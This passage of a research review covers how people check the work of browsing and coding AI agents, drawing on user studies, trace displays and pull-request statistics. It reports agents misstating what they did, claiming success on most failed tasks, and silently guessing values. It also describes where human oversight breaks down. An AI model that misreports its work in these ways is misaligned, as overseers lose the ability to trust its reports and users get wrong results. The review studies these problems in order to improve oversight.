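The first study had participants give the agent three tasks at once so that they would have to switch between them. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, list a recipe site's tuna appetizers, and calculate how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could change the plan, take over the browser, or try again.

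Of the finished attempts, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong. The most common problem in the aquarium answers was the price of a child's ticket, which the agent estimated in six cases when it couldn't find it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching then.

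The ten wrong answers show how badly people and the agent did together, but they don't show what share of the agent's errors people caught. The three out of six for the guessed price is closer to that rate, though six cases are very few. No participants did the tasks one at a time for comparison, so the study can't show whether multitasking made people miss more errors.

Eight of the 12 people wanted to leave an agent running, do something else and come back to review its work. But nine found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to understand. One said that if they didn't check immediately, "it's hard for me to go back". Another described drifting away during a run and then wondering "what actually happened?". This person liked having screenshots of the key moments.

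Several participants looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only if something in it seemed unlikely. Checking this way would not expose a guessed ticket price, which looks like any other. Others saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and said "I'm just gonna trust it".

### Three shorter displays

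For the second study, the researchers made three summaries of the trace by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. The third display had a checklist of requirements that had to be met for the answer to be right, for example that a train fare was for a Friday. It also listed assumptions, which were choices that affected the answer, for example that the family wanted no guests on its membership.

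Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task earlier and were returning to find it finished. They decided whether its answer was correct, and could open the full trace. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Time on wrong answers | 427 seconds | 294 seconds | 542 seconds |
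| Accuracy on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Time on correct answers | 320 seconds | 574 seconds | 492 seconds |

Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, so the errors shown with requirements and assumptions may simply have been easier to find. The percentages are based on only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. For some tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct response. The times include thinking aloud and typing.

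People who saw the requirements and assumptions also went back to the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some did so because the list seemed disconnected from what the agent had done. The extra reading may explain part of the higher accuracy.

### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

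A summary of an agent's steps can look the same whether the answer is right or wrong. To compare aquarium prices, an agent should find the ticket prices, multiply them by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart would show these steps even if the agent had guessed the child's price. A reader who approves of the steps has checked the plan and may assume that the agent carried it out properly. Similarly, adding a database column, writing the refund function and running the tests is a sensible way to build the function, so a summary of those steps could look right even if the code were wrong.

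Looking at the agent's process helps people catch errors when the agent has skipped a step. One task required the agent to check whether the author of a review had a child, and a participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had not done so.

Evidence could also be falsely reassuring. A participant who accepted a wrong answer said the display had evidence "for all the criteria that I can think of". The developer who never thought of discounted orders could say the same about her refund code. A list of assumptions can help here by including something the reader had not considered. One participant also preferred the list because it was the only display that showed what the agent could not find.

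Participants liked the requirements and assumptions best overall, but the eight who ranked the displays by how well they would support checking put the full trace first. They valued its detail, even though people using it in the first study had missed important errors.

### Faster checking without more errors caught

The third study combined these ideas in one display. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant part of the trace.

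Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the order of the displays and which tasks went with each display. They asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

People who caught an error did so 41 seconds faster on average with the new display. Individual times typically varied by about 62 seconds, so the difference was about two thirds of that variation. Hedges' g, a measure of effect size, is this ratio with a small correction for small samples. Here it was −0.65, with the minus sign indicating a shorter time. By convention, an effect of 0.2 in either direction is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

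| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The accuracy figures come to 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the ordinary trace and 37 with the new display. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The new display did better only because people rejected no correct answers when using it, compared with two when using the ordinary trace.

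The twelve participants' results show that experienced users can miss these errors, and their explanations suggest why. The sample is too small to rule out an effect of the new display on accuracy, since the interval runs from a medium-sized harm to a large benefit. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but this could be chance because the interval for speed includes zero. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero. These last two intervals are probably too narrow, because some of the judgements behind them came from the same person.

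Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the display made people too confident. The ticks relied on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Participants could use a browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in results between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

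### Going back to the web pages

People can look at the pages a browsing agent used instead of relying on its account. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) analysed 96 runs by browsing agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly scrolling, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their software, HANSEL, picks out the important pages and opens them live, with the agent's search terms and filters in place and the relevant parts highlighted. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user had asked for Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it on the page.

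Fourteen people checked eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and an ordinary display with links to the agent's sources. The full trace was available with both:

| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Time, when the final answer was right | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Right final answer after the agent's was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Right final answer after the agent's was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
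| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically reliable, but the overall difference in accuracy was not. On the wrong answers, there were 19 successes out of 28 compared with 17. Participants also had to supply the right answer, so someone who noticed an error but couldn't correct it counted as a failure.

HANSEL may have saved time partly because people checked less themselves. With the ordinary display, some began by redoing the task in a separate browser, without relying on the agent's answer. Among the cases that ended with a right answer, nobody began this way with HANSEL. Zhang and colleagues also saw some people check that the agent had taken the expected actions without checking whether those actions were correct. The participants knew they were being watched and had been asked to submit correct answers, so people at home may check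 less.

A newer kind of flowchart gave better results than the one in the second trace study. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built Trace2Flow to turn a finished run into an editable graph. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs that contained mistakes by the agent or in the original instructions. They understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph than in a comparison condition based on the prompt alone.

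This is consistent with the earlier result, which compared a flowchart with other summaries rather than with no summary. People using Trace2Flow also succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. In the aquarium example, a person would use the graph to find where the child's price came from and then look for that price on the aquarium's website.

### Checking before the agent has finished

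Long runs are harder to review than short ones, so checking the work partway through may help. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), eight people first tried Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. The most frequent error was that what the agent reported doing didn't match what it did. In one case, the list of actions included a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th selected. When people saw that a result was wrong, they usually went back to the beginning and looked for the first bad step.

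The researchers then built a model of when to check. One of their shopping tasks has eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, and an error spoils every step after it. The chance that the whole run is right is 0.875⁸, or 34%. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo this many steps on average:

8 − (0.875 + 0.875² + … + 0.875⁸) = 3.4

With another check after the fourth step, the average falls to 2.2. At 20 seconds a step, the extra check saves about 24 seconds of repeated work. If each step had a 98% chance of being right, it would save only six seconds. (The full model also counts the time people spend checking and looking for the error.)

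In an experiment with simulated agents, 48 people finished tasks 13.5% faster when they also checked at points chosen by the model, and 81% preferred this to checking only at the end. Each check took 38% less time because people had fewer steps to consider. The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but slightly lengthened the task when it came late.

The model assumes that people always recognize a wrong result when they check it, but the trace studies contradict this. It also assumes that someone is there to check. An agent that stopped after its fourth step while its user was in a meeting would lose far more time than the check could save. If the agent can continue safely, it could instead save its intermediate results for the user to review one at a time after the meeting.

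### Supervising an agent on manipulative pages

Some websites use dark patterns, which are designs that try to mislead visitors, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 web pages with one dark pattern each and tested six agents on them. Four used Browser Use with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two were Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator.

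Operator did best, so the researchers used it to study supervision. Twenty-two people did eight of the tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping the rest counted as disagreement.

The average rate of avoiding the tricks was 72% when people worked alone and 85% when they supervised. Supervision went with better results for ten tricks, the same results for four and worse results for two. But Operator deserves much of the credit, because it had avoided 11 of the tricks in the earlier test without help. On the other five, it had stopped to ask the user, so these are a better test of what the supervisors contributed:

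| Trick | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful settings selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Unnecessary registration presented as required | 40% | 25% |

Only about 11 people contributed to each percentage, but the improvement on the first two tricks is large. People often avoided a trick without recognizing it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. This also left the task undone.

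People noticed slightly less of the manipulation when they supervised the agent, reporting that they saw nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several supervisors had looked only at the product the agent chose, and two had examined only the tab it opened. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then revisited the website and decided the bags might be too small.

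Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling, meaning that people concentrate on one thing and miss what is around it. The use of recordings may have caused some of it, since a recording shows only what the agent looked at. Following the screen also took a lot of attention. Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice.

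Narrowed attention can protect people, since someone who never sees a false "only two left" label on another product can't be rushed into buying it. But they also can't tell whether the agent chose the best product, and neither can someone who comes back later and sees only the final choice.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising an agent on live web pages, with 48 participants. The method affected how often people encountered a problematic action more reliably than whether they could correct one they could see. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based methods, but people's success at stepping in didn't improve as much. This fits the trace studies, where people could still miss a bad step in a good plan.

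### Better agents that still report success

Agents have improved since these experiments. The HANSEL study used runs from OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which solved only about 40% of the benchmark tasks. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Qwen3.7-Plus and tested it on 361 desktop computer tasks from the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. The agent scored 82.9, compared with 72.4 for people, and they list a score of 86.0 for Claude Fable 5.

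Fewer errors mean less harm, but people may miss a larger share of the errors that remain, as happened in the experiments on rare targets. In the controlled trace studies, at least half the answers were wrong, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right.

The agent's own report is little help in finding the failures. Kumar and colleagues' agent failed to fully complete 71 tasks but reported success on 64 of them. In the runs where it reported success, it had completed 80.7% of the tasks, barely above its overall rate of 80.3%.

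The trace was more informative. Kumar and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "different approach". Their counts work out to failure rates of 31% for runs with such a phrase and 7% for runs without one. Part of this gap arises because failed runs were longer and so had more room for these phrases. Software could still search a trace for them quickly and point a returning user to the relevant steps. The search would miss a ticket price that the agent guessed without expressing doubt.

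Users may also underestimate how easily they can miss such failures. In a survey reported in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than other people did. This is consistent with people remembering only the failures they noticed. Someone who has never caught an agent misreporting its work may have had a reliable agent, or may have believed false reports.

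## How people check code that an agent returns

A developer who doubts a refund function has to think of an order that the code might handle wrongly, work out what should happen to it, and then see what the code does. She can't look up the answer, as she could look up a browsing agent's ticket price on the aquarium's website. The experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* followed programmers through these three steps closely enough to show where they go wrong.

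### Six tasks with hidden defects

The study included 36 people aged 19 to 35, most with intermediate skills in the programming language Python. Each did six small programming tasks for a gym, such as adding up members' charges. They asked a coding agent to write a function, and its code went straight into the file. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, or reopen the written requirements. Before handing in the work, they had to run a set of automatic checks and get a pass. They couldn't see the checks, and they were warned that a pass didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

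Everyone encountered each of three conditions twice. The agent's code could be correct, it could have a fault that made the checks fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem, or it could have a silent defect that the checks missed. One outcome is missing, so the results cover 71 silent defects. Participants repaired 28 of them, or 39%, but the rate depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | What the agent's code did wrong | Repaired |
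|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges and refunds | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags in the final sorting step | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Kept a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Report each machine's current status | Kept the first-listed reading instead of the latest one | 4 of 12 |
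| List who attended each class | Left out members who had already attended another class | 3 of 12 |
| Merge overlapping time slots in a room | Also merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 |

The overall rate could have been much higher or lower with different defects, so the 39% is weak evidence of how many defects people catch in ordinary work.

Participants did best on the task that most resembles the refund example. Someone could expose the defect in that task's code by charging a member, refunding the same amount and checking whether the balance came to zero. If the developer tried this on her shop's code with a full-price order, everything would look right. To find the defect this way, she has to think of using a discounted order. The gym programmers also had a task description that mentioned refunds, while the developer's request didn't mention discounts.

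### Where the checking broke down

The researchers classified what participants asked the agent and which examples they ran, and combined this with logs of their other actions. They could then see how far each of the 71 cases got:

| Stage | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 | 92% |
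| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognized the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Repaired it | 26 | 87% |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways. The paper describes these repairs inconsistently, but at least one involved reading and editing the code directly. The total of 28 counts only repaired defects; participants noticed slightly more, between 30 and 32 (42% to 45%).

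Nearly everyone did some extra checking, and most of those who looked in a relevant place repaired the defect. The largest loss came when participants chose what to check. That step lost 38% of the cases that reached it, almost as much as the other four steps combined. If all 65 cases had included a relevant check and the later steps had succeeded at the same rate, participants would have repaired about 42 defects along this route instead of 26.

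In 23 cases, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. One participant ran the available tests and reported, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another looked for what the example for the tags task left out, noticed that it never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail.

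Participants could run a relevant check and still miss the defect. In five cases, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. For example, testing a cancelled charge would not reveal that the code ignores refunds. In another five, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't realize what it meant.

The boundary between generic and relevant checks is less exact than it looks in the table. Two researchers independently classified a sample of the material and agreed on 75% of it. The logs also don't record what people checked in their heads, so someone who read the right line and wrongly decided it was fine might count as having made only generic checks.

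### How an absence could affect the choice of a check

A person who has forgotten everything about a task can still rerun the tests or ask the agent whether it is sure. But to choose a relevant check, the developer has to recall and connect the facts that customers should get back what they paid, that the shop gives discounts, and that her request didn't say which price to use. She may not think of all of these after a forty-five-minute meeting, and she doesn't know that the agent had to choose a price, because it did so while she was out. Lost context should therefore do most of its harm when people choose a check, the step where the participants already lost the most cases.

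It should do less harm when she looks at the result of a test, because she can easily see that a $100 refund on an $80 payment is wrong, but choosing which order to test is harder.

*Looks Fine to Me* did not vary absence or interruption, so all of this is inference. Its participants did short tasks in one session and could open the requirements with a click. They had little time to forget anything, yet they still failed most often at choosing what to check. Perhaps the main difficulty is thinking of unusual cases at all, and an interruption such as a meeting would add little to it. People might even check better after a break, as some of the research on anaesthetists' breaks hints.

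An experiment could test whether forgetting the requirements affects how people check an agent's code by randomly assigning half the participants to another task while the agent works. If forgetting matters, the two groups should first differ when they choose how to check the code, and the difference should shrink when the requirements stay on the screen.

### Confidence, time and skill

Participants rated their confidence, out of 5, that each solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to repair the defect, their confidence was 4 or 5. Average confidence was barely higher when they had repaired the defect (4.3 compared with 4.1 in the first round). A manager who asks the returning developer whether she is sure will therefore learn very little about whether the code is correct.

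People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when each person's ratings were compared with one another. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they repaired. However, they gave these ratings after finishing the task, so finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

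Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Anyone who found the defect also had to repair it, so the difference doesn't mean that five more minutes would have been enough to catch it in the other tasks. People who repaired the defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, which suggests that some of the time went into thinking. Typing rate and mouse movement did not distinguish the two groups, and neither eye tracking nor a heart-rate watch did so reliably. Software that judges reviewers by how busy they look could easily rate those who repair defects below those who miss them.

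Better programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. A skilled programmer has seen many lists arrive in the wrong order and knows to test the code with one. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, perhaps because someone can delegate hundreds of tasks and learn how to write a request without learning where code tends to fail.

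Participants also improved during the session, from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One person who had expected to pass all three concluded that "there might be a trap". In the second round, people were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized more of the defects. The share who chose a relevant check rose from 50% to 63%, though this could be chance. The design can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. A developer at work gets such feedback late, if at all, because the overpaid refunds might go unnoticed until someone goes through the accounts.

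### One success after a visible failure

A failed check gives people an obvious reason to distrust the agent. When a silent defect came in the task right after a failed check, participants repaired 12 of 24 (50%). When one task with correct code came between the failed check and the defect, they repaired 1 of 11 (9%).

The second group had only six people, so one careful participant could have noticeably changed the result. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But they found it only by splitting up a comparison that had shown no difference, in which people repaired about 40% of silent defects whether the defects came before or after the visible failure. Everyone had also seen a visible failure by the second round. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

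If the effect is real, a visible failure makes people careful only very briefly. The researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI fit this idea. One recalled that an invented article "snapped me out of it". Another said that "once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Users of a reliable agent seldom get such a reminder, which may also help explain the falling refusal rates for dangerous commands.

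### Developers' preparations and shortcuts

The gym programmers had to judge a finished function. In ordinary work, developers can make this judgement easier before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described four kinds of oversight: control in advance, joint planning, monitoring during the run, and review afterward.

Control in advance means setting limits before giving the agent a task. Some developers kept a list of things the agent must never delete, or a file of standing instructions that they kept improving. Others used the default settings. In joint planning, developers worked out a plan with the agent and split large jobs into pieces they could test separately. When planning went badly, one developer wrote the central lines of code and left the rest to the agent.

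These preparations especially help someone who is about to leave, because she makes them while she still remembers what she wants. The developer in the example might have noticed during planning that she had to specify a price. Monitoring would have helped her less, since she was in a meeting. The interviewees may have neglected monitoring because they gave their agents fairly small tasks and felt they could wait for the result.

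They talked most about review. Some were very strict, and one approved every line because colleagues make decisions that rely on knowing exactly how the code works. But another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow partly because they hadn't written the code. One person wanted to make a very small change, "like font size or something", and spent quite some time finding out how the code worked. Repairs added to the work because an agent may change other things when it fixes a problem. If the developer discovers the list price and asks the agent to correct it, she has to review the code again.

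To keep up, the interviewees used shortcuts, several of which would have missed the refund error. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, much as some people accepted a browsing agent's wrong answer because its steps seemed reasonable. Others skimmed the code or the agent's explanations for anything odd.

Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was right. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for making the tests capture what the product's designers want. The condition is sensible, but people seldom meet it. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) cites a survey in which developers rarely wrote tests before prompting an AI tool. Instead, the agent usually writes the tests along with the code, so it can build the same misunderstanding into both, as it did with the refunds.

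Developers also trusted agents more where they knew less. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers were similar. Agreement is good evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes. But if the request doesn't specify which price to refund, both may wrongly pick the list price.

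Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more code than anyone can read, and developers probably couldn't manage without any. The shortcuts all let a reviewer skip deciding what to check, the step where the gym programmers did worst, because the plan, the test report and the second agent's answer are already there.

### The effort of checking

Deciding what to check is also tiring. The CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts* reviews an experiment in which Fan, Liu and colleagues tried to measure this. Sixty people did three Python tasks. The researchers compared AI suggestions inside the code, a chat window, a structured way of prompting and no AI. All three kinds of help used the same language model. With AI, people finished faster, made fewer mistakes and had a lower workload.

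The researchers also calculated an index of verification load from signs such as failed runs, rewritten code, pauses and switches between activities. This load partly accounted for a rise in stress and fatigue from task to task. A difficult task can cause failed runs, pauses and stress, so the index may partly measure difficulty. The index also counts pauses as a burden, while in *Looks Fine to Me* time without typing was associated with finding the defect. Pauses can be both a burden and a help, because the thinking that catches mistakes may well be what tires people.

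In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI help increased the workload of people trying to understand existing code. It did so for short and long programs, and for people with little or much experience. The paper attributes this to readers having to both understand the code and compare the AI's account with their own. People who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but they needed just as much extra attention when they used it.

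The two studies' workload results may differ because people in the first had to write code, so the AI saved them some work. People in the second were reading code that already existed, and the AI gave them one more thing to check. A developer who returns to code that an agent has finished is also a reader, and if she asks the agent to explain the code, she has to check the explanation as well.

Both experiments studied assistants that help a person at work, not agents that work alone. In two rounds of questions for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), engineers described a shift from writing code to supervising it. That shift goes further when an agent works alone.

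Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared a coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, with a coding agent, OpenHands, in *Code with Me or for Me?*. Twenty students who regularly used Copilot but had never used an agent worked with both tools. Their tasks included fixing bugs in large existing programs and collecting data from the web.

| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
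| The person's own time per correct solution | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's running time | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

People solved more than twice as many tasks with the agent as without it, with half the effort. The total time hardly changed, so the saved effort is useful only if they can do other things while the agent runs. Participants in this study had one task at a time, and one participant remarked on "just kind of sitting there". The experiment therefore shows the benefit of delegation when people stay with the task, although they usually leave it while an agent works.

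People using the agent shifted toward overseeing it while it debugged. They often asked it to run the code and explain its changes, whereas Copilot users ran the code themselves. Just over half said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference was not statistically significant. One student said that "bad code and errors" from Copilot had helped them understand the changes. Another complained to the agent about ten new files, each with more than a thousand lines.

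A better agent can evidently improve the final result even if its user understands less of it. But Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the unsuccessful participants believed their solution was correct, so readers cannot calculate a catch rate. The study dates from April and May 2025, and today's agents would surely solve more of the tasks without help.

### Reviews of agents' pull requests

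Laboratory participants know that someone will look at their answers. Most evidence about everyday review comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A developer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, others can comment on it, and someone merges it into the project or rejects it.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 7% of developers said they reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as other pull requests. More than half paid extra attention to whether the changes were needlessly large or complicated. Just over half found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with what agents produce. 63% compared the code with the requirements to judge it, which is probably the best way to catch a silent defect, as long as someone has written the requirement down or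 still remembers it.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular projects and found that 61% had no recorded review. The figure sounds alarming, but projects differ in how much they review anything. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, their counts give a different picture:

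| | By agents | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 41% | 35% |
| Reviewed by AI and at least one person | 24% | 14% |
| Reviewed only by people | 6% | 17% |

At least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them. About a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% of their comments on other people's work. Not all the remaining comments were careful evaluations, since Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as "thanks".

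When a pull request has no recorded review, the developer who gave the agent the task may still have read the code on her own computer before merging it. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the person who invoked the agent was the only one who examined the code in 40% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of people's pull requests had no independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's work depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer or as the author. In those 40% of cases, no colleague had a chance to notice what that person had forgotten.

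Studies also disagree about whether review is getting better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to around 14% in early 2026, about the same share as for people's pull requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, they put less effort into comments on individual lines, and they took much longer to respond. Approval of people's code in the same projects fell.

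Both trends could be real, since more pull requests may get a review while each reviewer looks less closely. But a rising approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers catch a smaller share of defects, because experienced reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience, even after allowing for the calendar date and the size of the change. It did not find the predicted decline in the language of reviewers' comments. This weakens the case that reviewers were approving changes by reflex, though a person can write a thoughtful comment about one line and miss a defect in the next.

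Other research measured the amount of discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes a study of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. But Agarwal and colleagues found less discussion of agents' pull requests. Neither finding shows how many defects people caught, since extra rounds could mean careful reviewers or poor code.

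Later repairs come closer to showing what reviewers missed. According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of merged agent pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's pull requests, which implies a rate of about 2.8% for those. Information available at the time of merging, such as the amount of review activity, barely helped predict which changes would later need a fix. A model that read the code itself did somewhat better at predicting which pull requests someone would later modify. Given one that was modified and one that wasn't, it would rank the modified one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

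The 4.5% includes only defects that someone found and fixed within a month. The refund error might take longer to find, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain. GitHub's timestamps could show whether code needs more fixes when its reviewer returns to it late. But people probably put off reviewing the hardest changes, which would confound the comparison, much as long operations did in the Ontario study of anaesthetists.
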